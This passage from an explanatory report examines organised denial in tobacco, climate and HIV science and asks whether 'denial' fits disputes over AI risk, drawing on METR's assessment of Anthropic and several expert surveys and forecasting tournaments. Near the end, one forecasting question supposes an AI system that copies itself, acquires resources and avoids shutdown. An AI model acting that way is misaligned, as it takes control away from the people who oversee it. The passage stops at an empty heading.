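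Boykoff and Boykoff did not measure what readers believed, and they said they were not claiming simple cause and effect. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) noted that polls showed most Americans already accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. Balanced coverage may have had more effect on whether people thought scientists agreed. In 2010 only about half of Americans recognised that most scientists agreed on climate change, and by 2016 the share was still below 70%. American newspapers may also have been unusually cautious. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* cites a comparison of 2001 and 2007 coverage in which two American newspapers used twice as many words suggesting uncertainty as two Spanish ones.

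### Money and the content of contrarian texts

*Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2015), by the sociologist Justin Farrell, examined whether corporate money was connected with what sceptical groups wrote. Farrell used a program to identify the themes in 40,785 texts that 164 organisations produced between 1993 and 2013. According to the campaigning website DeSmog, 84 of the organisations had taken money from ExxonMobil, from foundations linked to the Koch brothers, who owned a large oil and chemicals company, or from both. These groups were more likely than the others to produce polarising texts, and their themes developed differently over time. For example, they increasingly wrote that climate change is a natural cycle and that carbon dioxide is beneficial.

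Farrell's results could mean that donors shaped the message, but they also fit the think tanks' own explanation, that donors support groups whose opinions they already share. Researchers would need to know what the same group wrote before and after a grant, and what it would have written without one, to tell which explanation is right. Better funding records might help. When Coan and colleagues tried to match the claims of conservative think tanks with grants from their main donors, gaps in the records left them with only 14 observations.

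In a related study, Farrell found that the language of these organisations and that of the mainstream media became more alike over the same 20 years. Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019) note in *Influence and seepage* that this does not establish who influenced whom. Journalists may have picked up think tanks' arguments, or both may have been responding to the same events.

### What one misleading message does

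Experiments can establish cause and effect because researchers decide at random who sees a message. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) first showed six common sceptical claims to a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. The claim that scientists disagree was the most familiar and the most persuasive. For their main experiment, they took this claim from a real petition, which its organisers say more than 31,000 American scientists have signed. The petition states that there is no evidence that carbon dioxide will cause catastrophic warming in the foreseeable future.

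They then asked 2,167 people online what percentage of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, and asked again after showing each person one of six combinations of messages. The accurate message was a pie chart showing that 97% of climate scientists had reached that conclusion.

| What people saw | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Change in points |
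|---|---|---|---|
| A word puzzle | 72.2% | 72.5% | +0.4 |
| The pie chart | 70.6% | 90.3% | +19.7 |
| The petition | 72.0% | 63.1% | −9.0 |
| The pie chart, then the petition | 73.5% | 73.0% | −0.5 |
| The pie chart, a general warning, then the petition | 73.3% | 79.8% | +6.5 |
| The pie chart, a detailed warning, then the petition | 71.2% | 83.9% | +12.7 |

The petition cancelled the whole effect of the pie chart. The general warning, that politically motivated groups try to make scientists look divided, preserved about a third of the chart's effect. The detailed warning preserved about two-thirds. It added facts about the petition, including that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science and that some of the names, such as Charles Darwin's, were fake.

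The pie chart alone raised Republicans' estimate by 23 points, more than it raised Democrats'. When the petition followed without a warning, Republicans' estimate ended eight points below where it had started. Republicans who saw only the petition lowered their estimate by nine points, so the eight-point drop isn't evidence that the pie chart backfired. The six groups included only 390 Republicans in total, so these averages are imprecise.

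The experiment tested whether people could say how many scientists agree, minutes after reading a number. It found little effect on whether they thought climate change was happening or caused by people, or on how much they worried about it. The petition always came last, which may have made it more memorable than the pie chart. In real life, people hear both messages many times over many years, often from sources they have chosen. The experiment shows that a single well-chosen claim can undo the effect of an accurate one in the short run, but it did not measure the effect of a campaign lasting several decades.

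Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, John Cook and colleagues gave some of their 392 American participants text from the same petition's website. Those who strongly supported free markets became less likely to accept human-caused warming, while those who did not support them became more likely to accept it. A real campaign that works like this may widen a political divide while barely changing average opinion.

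### Seepage into science

Denial may affect scientists too. In *Seepage*, Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015) argue that outside attacks can lead researchers to take weaker positions than they otherwise would, even while rebutting the attacks. They propose three psychological reasons. Scientists whom critics call alarmist may play down a risk to avoid fitting the description. A loud minority may lead members of the majority to think, wrongly, that few colleagues share their view. Since people tend to believe that propaganda influences others more than themselves, scientists may not notice its effect on their own work.

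Lewandowsky and colleagues give the example of the slower rise in surface temperatures after 1998. By 2006, contrarians were claiming that global warming had stopped. Scientists then published more than 200 papers about the "pause" or "hiatus", and the IPCC adopted the term "hiatus" even though the German government warned that it was misleading. All the papers concluded that greenhouse warming was continuing. But the team notes that researchers had made no comparable effort to explain the unusually fast warming in the 15 years up to 2007. In *On the definition and identifiability of the alleged "hiatus" in global warming*, three members of the team then tested many definitions of the slowdown and found that it was not unusual under any of them.

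Richard Betts, a climate scientist at the UK Met Office, disagreed. Lewandowsky summarises Betts's objections and replies to them in *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*. Betts argued that scientists had long studied short-term variation and had new reasons to, because governments wanted forecasts for the coming decade to help them adapt. Lewandowsky replied that some papers had presented the slowdown as a challenge to greenhouse theory, although scientists had always known that temperatures do not rise in step with carbon dioxide. Benjamin Santer, whom industry groups had attacked over chapter 8, was one of 11 researchers who argued in 2016 that the slowdown was real and that explaining it was useful.

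Establishing whether denial has influenced climate scientists' own work, an effect called seepage, would require knowing what they would have studied if nobody had claimed that warming had stopped. Personal testimony is more direct evidence. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University told Lewandowsky that he suspected the attacks on him caused him "to water down what I say". In another researcher's interviews with scientists who had faced legal demands for their emails, all said they had changed how they communicated, and many had begun to censor themselves. These accounts make seepage plausible but don't show how common it is or whether it has changed any published finding.

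In a 2019 paper, Lewandowsky and colleagues tried to estimate the possible effect of organised denial with a model of 1,000 simulated scientists. In 1950, the scientists start out believing there is a 1% chance that the climate is changing. Each year they calculate the recent temperature trend from real measurements, exchange estimates five times and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Without contrarians, they are virtually certain by about 2000 that the climate is changing. The researchers then made some of the scientists contrarians, who look only at the last three years and discount any warming they find. Simulated scientists who looked at only three years but did not discount the warming still came to accept it, so cherry-picking alone did not sustain denial.

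Contrarians caused no visible delay in agreement when they made up 3% of the agents, about their real share among climate scientists, and had no more than their share of the conversation. Larger or louder minorities delayed agreement but never prevented it. Seepage during the "pause" appeared only when contrarians supplied at least 20% of the messages that scientists heard. Lewandowsky and colleagues think the larger shares are realistic because bloggers and think tanks also take part in the debate, but they have no measurement of how much attention scientists give these groups.

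The model also included 1,000 members of the public, who had no data and relied on what scientists and contrarians told them. Even when 20% of the messages were contrarian, the public eventually agreed with the scientists. It remained unconvinced only when contrarians had about half of the airtime, as they would if every story gave both sides equal time. However, the simulated public accepted climate change much later than real Americans, who had accepted it to roughly the present extent 20 years earlier. Like Weatherall and colleagues' model, this one leaves out political attitudes and how much people trust a source.

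### Party cues and material interests

*Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?* (Rode and Ditto, 2021) cites a review of earlier research in which political party and ideology were two of the strongest predictors of doubt about climate change. Most voters cannot judge the science for themselves, so they may adopt the positions of politicians they trust or reject those of politicians they dislike.

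Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that the second reaction was decisive. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into measures of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014 and compared these with statements by politicians and others in the news. Scepticism followed the messages of party leaders, especially Democrats, and Republican voters became more sceptical as Democrats spoke more about the issue. An experiment with about 3,000 Americans supported this explanation. If it is right, a Democratic president who explains the scientific consensus may make Republicans less likely to believe it. *From Doubt to Distrust* also argues that manufactured doubt does not fully explain the partisan gap and explains it less and less well over time.

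Party cues and organised denial are difficult to separate. A politician who doubts climate science may have taken his arguments from a think tank, so the denial campaign's influence would look like a party cue. Democratic leaders may have provoked Republican voters, but the campaign gave those voters a respectable reason to disagree. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes climate change as an issue that was once hard for everyone but is now easy for many people, who react out of habit and loyalty. If so, organised denial may have mattered most in the 1990s, before the parties took firm positions.

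Material interests can also explain resistance without any false beliefs, as Canada's reversal on asbestos suggests. A coal miner may accept climate science and still vote against a carbon tax. Companies with the most to lose are also the most likely to pay for denial, so a country with a large fossil fuel industry will tend to have both strong economic objections and a strong denial campaign. This makes it hard to tell from comparisons between countries which of the two delayed a policy.

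### From beliefs to treaties

A campaign could affect a treaty by changing news coverage, then public opinion, then the votes of legislators and finally a government's position in the negotiations. Each study described here examines only one or two of these steps.

Changing public opinion may do little to change policy. Writing for the Breakthrough Institute, Merkley and Stecula note that American congressional elections have become less competitive, so Republicans don't risk their seats by voting against climate policies that most of the country supports. A denial campaign could also succeed without changing public opinion, by giving a few legislators a reason to oppose a treaty. *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* reports that contrarian arguments have become more common in the US Congress, but legislators may be using them to justify votes they had already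 decided on.

The Kyoto Protocol, which the United States signed but never ratified, shows why the effect of organised denial is hard to measure. In July 1997, months before governments agreed on the treaty, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that spared developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution did not dispute the science. The American Petroleum Institute's plan to spread doubt about the science dates from April 1998, so it cannot explain the vote. But industry groups had already been lobbying against emissions limits for eight years when the Senate voted, stressing both cost and uncertainty. Perhaps the Senate would have voted the same way without them. This is hard to test because there is no otherwise similar country without such a campaign to compare with the United States.

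## How can organised denial be told from honest dissent?

Mistaking an honest critic for a denier can silence useful criticism. Michael Siegel, an American public health researcher, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities before he began criticising anti-smoking groups for exaggerating how brief exposure to second-hand smoke affects the heart. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, Siegel recounts that people called him a traitor, accused him of taking tobacco money and expelled him from a tobacco policy email list.

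Even a plea for civility can provoke such charges. The journalists Jeanne Lenzer and Shannon Brownlee wrote an essay asking scientists to treat their opponents as colleagues. BMJ's *An open plea for dignity and respect in science* (2021), which defends the two, reports that critics then asked publications not to print their work again. The magazine *Undark* dropped Brownlee from its advisory board.

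Mistaking organised denial for honest dissent allows companies to buy doubt. People who took the tobacco industry's research committee for an ordinary scientific body gave its doubts more weight than they deserved.

### Five marks of denialism

The best-known test comes from *Denialism*, by the public health specialists Diethelm and McKee (2009). They define denialism as rhetoric that creates the appearance of a real debate to reject something on which scientists agree. Denialists allege a conspiracy, promote fake experts, cite only the papers that suit them, demand more certainty than research can provide (as tobacco companies did when they insisted on "proof"), and misrepresent the evidence or reason badly.

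HIV denial is hard to identify by looking for corporate money. The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg argued that the virus does not cause AIDS, although drug companies stood to lose if people believed him. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, took such views seriously, and his government's treatment policies led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. The five marks can still be used to recognise this kind of denial. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* matches common tropes of science denial with passages from *The Real Anthony Fauci*, a book by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who later became US health secretary. The passages portray the medical consensus as a religion and its defenders as agents of the drug industry.

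The marks work less well for ruling out honest critics. Anyone who said in 1990 that cigarette companies were conspiring to deceive the public would have shown one of the marks, alleging a conspiracy, yet a judge later found that the companies had done so. McKee and Diethelm (2010), in *How the growth of denialism undermines public health*, connect selectivity with confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits one's beliefs. Honest scientists have this habit too. West (2016), in *The Denialism Frame*, a post on Judith Curry's climate blog, calls the whole approach "inadequately testable". West writes from the climate sceptics' side, but the complaint is partly fair, because the test doesn't specify how many marks an argument must show to count as denial.

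Fake expertise is easier to measure than the other signs of organised denial. The Discovery Institute, which opposes the theory of evolution, lists more than 1,000 scientists who share its doubts, including surgeons and civil engineers. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* points out that the world has at least 10 million scientists in this broad sense, so 99.99% could still agree even if 1,000 dissent. But 500 dissenters might be significant if they all specialised in the subject.

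### When does dissent harm knowledge?

In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, the philosophers Biddle and Leuschner (2015) looked for a test that does not depend on anyone's motives. Their first example was the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that, by their account, offered scientists $10,000 for results contradicting the IPCC's fourth assessment. The offer looks corrupt, but they found it surprisingly hard to say why. Scientists often set out to obtain a particular result, and a desire for money or fame can even help science by spreading researchers over more approaches. Research by someone who cares about money and not at all about truth would be a problem, but outsiders can rarely prove that motive, and many climate sceptics are sincere.

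Biddle and Leuschner turned instead to what happens if a study is wrong. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, and it can justify different standards of evidence. For example, a scientist should want stronger evidence before declaring a drug safe than before passing a batch of belt buckles. They argue that dissent from a hypothesis harms the growth of knowledge if all of these conditions hold:

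- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research violates established standards in its field.
- The research avoids errors that would hurt producers at the cost of more errors that would hurt the public.
- Producers and the public are largely different people, so those who gain from the choice do not bear its risks.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, meets these conditions well. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harm to health, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that hardly responds to oestrogen, although bisphenol A is harmful because it resembles oestrogen. An expert group convened by a US government programme has said researchers should choose animals that respond to the type of substance they are testing.

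Poor research of this kind can slow science down because people with a stake in the result spread it and use it against other scientists. A badly argued attack on relativity would do little damage because no industry would gain from promoting it, but industries can gain from attacks on climate science. In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published the "hockey stick" graph, which shows a sharp rise in northern temperatures in the 20th century after centuries of little change. Two critics from outside climate science, Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, argued that the team's processing of tree-ring data had produced the shape. After *The Wall Street Journal* publicised their work, a congressman demanded Mann's computer code, funding sources and correspondence about IPCC reviews. Mann had to find lawyers and lost research time.

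Biddle and Leuschner say the critics broke a basic standard by discarding a real pattern in the data as noise. But in 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council agreed that the team's way of centring the data was not advisable, though it found that this made little difference to the result. The critics had therefore found a genuine weakness but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and a test that sorts dissent into harmful and harmless cannot easily classify such a case.

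### Can any test be reliable?

Two other philosophers, de Melo-Martín and Intemann, argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that all the proposed tests fail. Doubts about HIV and about childhood vaccines harm the companies that sell the treatments, so they do not meet Biddle and Leuschner's condition about producers. These cases limit the use of the four conditions but do not refute them, because the conditions are meant to be sufficient, not necessary. Researchers may also disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, as when one group sees a signal where another sees noise.

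Judging people by their financial interests instead would implicate defenders of the scientific consensus as well as its critics. Furman's review of *The Fight against Doubt* repeats the book's examples of Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety with investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former IPCC chair with investments in alternative energy.

In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, Miller tries to fix the test. He argues that dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, distributes the risks of error unfairly, or uses standards of evidence that could not produce meaningful results. His example of a bad standard is an industry study of maize modified to poison rootworms. Almost all the ladybirds that ate the maize had died after eight days, so in a later experiment the researcher stopped recording after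 seven and declared it safe for ladybirds.

Anyone who can read a study's methods can detect such a trick. Fairness is harder to judge, because the two sides may disagree about who is at risk. HIV denialists believed that the drugs caused the disease, so they thought treatment endangered patients. In such cases Miller would rely on whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge, judging partly by whether varied evidence and a diverse group of experts support it. This works for HIV but helps little where experts have not agreed.

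De Melo-Martín and Intemann conclude that societies can tolerate a lot of bad dissent if people trust scientists. Mbeki turned to fringe scientists because he suspected mainstream ones of racism, and without that distrust the fringe scientists would have had much less influence. In an earlier paper, *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, De Melo-Martín and Intemann call targeting dissent "both misguided and dangerous". Nash, in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science*, replies that leaving dissent alone can be dangerous too, and that targeting it is sometimes the best option. Elliott, in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, uses the dispute over Lyme disease to argue for managing the value judgements behind a disagreement instead of sorting dissent into good and bad.

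How reliable a test must be depends on how its result will be used. A journal that bans a critic needs to be almost certain, since a mistaken ban also excludes the critic's evidence. A journal that asks who funded a study can ask every author, and honest authors lose little by answering. The objections to policing dissent are therefore much stronger for exclusion than for disclosure.

### Money, soundness and response to evidence

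Accusations of denial often conflate three questions: who pays for a claim, whether the argument is sound, and whether the speaker responds to evidence. The answer to one does not always indicate the answers to the others.

| Case | Who paid? | Was the argument sound? | Did evidence change their position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon's climate researchers | An oil company | Yes, most of their forecasts were accurate | They reached the same conclusions as outside scientists |
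| DuPont on CFCs | A CFC producer | Reasonable at first | Yes, in 1988 |
| Duesberg on HIV | No company with a stake in his view | No | No |
| Cigarette companies after 1964 | The companies themselves | No | Not for more than thirty years |

Only the cigarette companies fit the definition of organised denial, although Exxon's researchers and DuPont also had corporate money, and Duesberg's argument was also unsound.

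Knowing that someone has a vested interest in a claim may not change readers' minds much. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports experiments in which a dissenter's vested interest had little or no effect on how people judged a scientific disagreement, and the dissenter's expertise mattered more.

The most direct sign of honest dissent is how a critic responds to evidence, but that evidence may take years to arrive. Critics can help observers judge them by saying in advance what would change their minds, as DuPont did in 1975.

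### Sceptics and "deniers" of AI risk

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, warned that people could use scepticism about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) as a political tool. He called scepticism "intellectual" when its purpose is to understand the subject better and "politicized" when it has some other purpose, and he accepted that a single statement can be both. Large companies might build superintelligence, and they would have a financial reason to resist regulation, as tobacco companies did.

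Baum thought organised denial of AI risk could be unusually effective. Much of the relevant expertise belongs to the people who would build the technology, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco also studied whether it causes cancer. Many computer scientists were already sceptical without any industry funding, partly because AI had failed to meet earlier expectations and the field had suffered for it. Researchers also could not settle the matter by testing, because the technology did not yet exist.

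Baum was warning about what might happen. He found no advertising campaigns, described most of the debate as constructive, and took no position on whether the sceptics were right. He also noted that companies might instead voice concern to look responsible and avoid regulation. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that companies now emphasise future dangers instead of sowing doubt.

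In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) distinguishes sceptics, who question how likely or severe the danger from superintelligence is, from "AI Risk Deniers", who reject all concern, even about systems already in use. He adapts his definition of denial from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial, so the term refers to doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". For future systems, he accepts that "skepticism" is the reasonable word, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test them yet.

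Yampolskiy's evidence for a consensus is thin. He cites industry coalitions and open letters with thousands of signatures, which show that many people want resources for AI safety, but not that most experts expect a catastrophe. Counting signatures is no better a measure of expert opinion here than in the dispute over evolution. He also classes most AI researchers as the "wrong experts" because they do not specialise in safety. He has a point, since someone who knows how to build a technology may not know how to make it safe. But people who already worry about a danger are more likely to study it, so agreement among them is weak evidence that the danger is real. He also mentions a 2009 panel of the main American AI association that was sceptical about large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems, so at least at that time, a group of prominent experts did not share the consensus he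 describes.

His definition is also too broad because it includes people who accept the risk but do not act on it, so a careless engineer could count as a denier. In a later survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) describe denialists as people who think that AI's benefits far outweigh its risks. That is partly a value judgement, which someone could reach without denying any finding. They promise to reveal critics' motivations "implicitly", but later concede that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has a hidden motive.

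Other writers use "denialism" for doubts about what AI can do. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, applies it to journalists who portray chatbots as incompetent. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, objects that the label dismisses critics without answering them. She rejects the idea that AI is inevitable but campaigns against harms from the systems companies sell today. The label could therefore apply to people worried about AI's harms, in Mounk's sense, or to enthusiasts for the technology, in Yampolskiy's.

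Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* says that the story of a coming superintelligence has "very little to do with any scientific consensus". If so, rejecting that story is not denial in the sense that rejecting the link between smoking and cancer is. The objection does not cover every claim about AI, since someone who says that no AI system has ever harmed anyone contradicts a documented record. Someone who doubts that a future system will escape human control, however, is disputing a forecast. The forecast may be correct and the doubter's reasons poor, but anyone who calls the doubter a "denier" first has to show that scientists agree on the forecast. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, avoid the problem by assessing the sceptics' arguments and leaving their motives aside.

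### Signs that outsiders can look for

No single sign proves organised denial, and each has possible innocent explanations.

| Sign | Can outsiders check it? | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden funding | Partly, through tax records and disclosure forms | An author forgot to declare a grant |
| Hidden authorship | Rarely, without internal papers | An editor helped only with the wording |
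| Scripted messages | Yes, by comparing texts | Allies openly share a briefing |
| A study designed to miss harm | Yes, if the methods are public | The researchers were inexperienced |
| Demands for proof that grow as evidence improves | Yes, from past statements | New results raised new questions |
| Claims that contradict the funder's own findings | Only if the findings are public | The speaker did not know about them |

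The signs of organised denial that are easiest to check tend to be the weakest evidence of it. Similar wording shows that people coordinated, but charities and trade unions also coordinate. *In the ‘Twilight Zone’* (2025) observes that attacks on science often imitate ordinary scientific criticism, which makes good and bad faith hard to tell apart.

A gap between a company's public claims and its private findings is much stronger evidence, because it suggests the company knew its claims were wrong. But outsiders seldom learn of such a gap until internal papers come out. Hidden authorship tends to emerge the same way. In 2025 a journal retracted a review from 2000 that had found the weedkiller glyphosate safe, after court papers suggested that employees of its manufacturer, Monsanto, had helped write the review without acknowledgement.

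Sometimes a company itself publishes the evidence. Some of Exxon's temperature forecasts appeared in scientific papers that anyone at the time could have compared with its advertisements. Outsiders can likewise compare what an AI developer's lobbyists tell legislators with its safety tests, but only with those it chooses to publish.

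## Why do experts disagree about AI risk?

Experts would disagree about AI risk even if nobody funded efforts to spread doubt. The term covers many harms, and the evidence for them varies. Investigators can document a fraud committed with an AI-generated voice. Economists can look for lost jobs in employment figures, though they must separate the effect of AI from other causes. But nobody can observe people permanently losing control of AI systems far more capable than today's, because no such systems exist. Two experts can therefore agree about every harm so far and still disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

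Claims about future systems rest on extrapolation. This is no reason to dismiss them, since Arrhenius was also extrapolating when he calculated the effect of carbon dioxide in 1896. But small differences in an assumed rate soon lead to large differences between forecasts. The nonprofit METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Over two years, those rates would produce 2.6 or 6 years of progress at the old pace. Even an exact figure would be of little help in predicting how the resulting systems would behave.

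There is also no agreed set of experts on AI risk. Machine learning researchers know how to build AI systems, but many have never studied how a technology might escape control or how a labour market adjusts to one. Security specialists, economists and philosophers understand some of these questions but may know little about how the systems work. A panel on AI risk needs all of these groups, but they do not share a standard of evidence.

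AI systems also change faster than researchers can study them. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives an example on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make software developers slightly slower. That result was soon out of date, and the same design no longer worked when her colleagues tried to study tools from late 2025. Developers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to risk doing their normal tasks without AI.

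### Who holds the evidence?

METR's staff examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The company let them interview its researchers and gave them test scores for unreleased models and data on how it trains its models. They estimated that the models' benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and thought that Anthropic's own use of AI in its research probably explained most of the current speed-up. They found no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but were not confident in this finding because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they received more detailed information.

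Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about how to synthesise it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they cannot tell without access to it. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

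Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His safety argument is plausible, but it applies to the same passages as the commercial one, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the decision to redact.

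This differs from what the tobacco companies did, because Anthropic invited the assessors in and readers know that information is missing. Companies also don't always redact so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The speed of a company's research is probably more commercially sensitive, but it is also one of the subjects on which a panel that reviews published work most needs outside evidence.

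### How far apart are the experts?

Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the first. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. The team asked some of them to estimate the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. In her *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, Grace reports that every version of the question had a median of 5% or 10%.

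The second survey is larger, and its respondents sound much calmer. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% said the benefits were greater or the two were balanced.

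| Who answered | When | Share of those invited | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 authors at six AI venues | 2023 | 15% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the version |
| 4,260 authors of online AI papers | Summer 2024 | 4.3% | The one thing that worries them most | 3% named existential risk |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Over two years after the 2023 survey | Chose to attend | Nearly the same as in 2023 | Median between 40 and 60% |

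The first two results are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The 3% figure also leaves out the 4% of answers about keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control, a qualification that RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* mentions. Citing one survey to show that researchers are alarmed, or the other to show that they are not, confuses how likely they think extinction is with which risks concern them most.

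Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

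Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, that the team paid people to reduce bias in who answered, and that few dropped out. People who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, which is good evidence that a committed minority did not produce the result. She also says that the other team had a lower response rate and left out about a fifth of its completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the analysis are 4.3% of the 99,516 invited.

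The 2023 survey is therefore the better guide to what authors at the main venues thought that year, but their forecasts may still be inaccurate. Grace herself advises treating them as rough estimates. People who rarely think in probabilities may write 5% when they mean something much smaller.

Estimates depend at least as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. The Harvard audience gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began, three times the researchers' figure. This is probably in large part because people who already worry about AI are more likely to attend. Well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from below 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for Roman Yampolskiy, whose definition of risk denial was discussed earlier, with Yoshua Bengio at 20%. Some of these numbers refer to extinction and others to a permanent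 loss of human power, so they are not directly comparable.

Repeated surveys of the same experts can show whether their views are converging. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys can help separate real changes of mind from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies predictions, began one in 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Much doubt would therefore remain even if they all settled on the same best guess.

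The panel's forecasts are also easy to misunderstand. For one question, panel members estimated what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented these estimates as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, and corrected this after readers objected, as the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show.

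### An attempt to reconcile the two sides

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute invited 169 people to a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Specialists in AI rated its dangers much higher than did superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. To find out why, the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Everyone in the concerned group was a specialist, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They exchanged arguments and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

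The concerned group finished with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics finished at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. One of the most useful questions the researchers found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected its answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

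Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) attributes the deadlock between sceptics and people concerned about AI risk to different expectations about the long-term future and different views on who carries the burden of proof, since both sides had seen the same arguments. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before accepting that an unprecedented disaster was likely, while the concerned group thought building something more capable than people was dangerous unless someone could show that it was safe. Experiments on today's systems can do little to settle where the burden of proof should lie.

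The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. The dispute was therefore partly about speed, with the sceptics expecting powerful AI to arrive later and change society more slowly.

The institute chose participants who disagreed strongly, so the gap between them is wider than the gap between typical experts. The sample was also small, at twenty-two people, and they met before AI agents were in wide use. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), appeared more than two years after the discussions.

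Track records have not settled who deserves more trust. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term forecasts made in 2022 across all the tournament's subjects and found that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. This counts somewhat against the sceptics' belief that progress will be slow, but it does not show that fast progress leads to catastrophe.

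### The evidence dilemma

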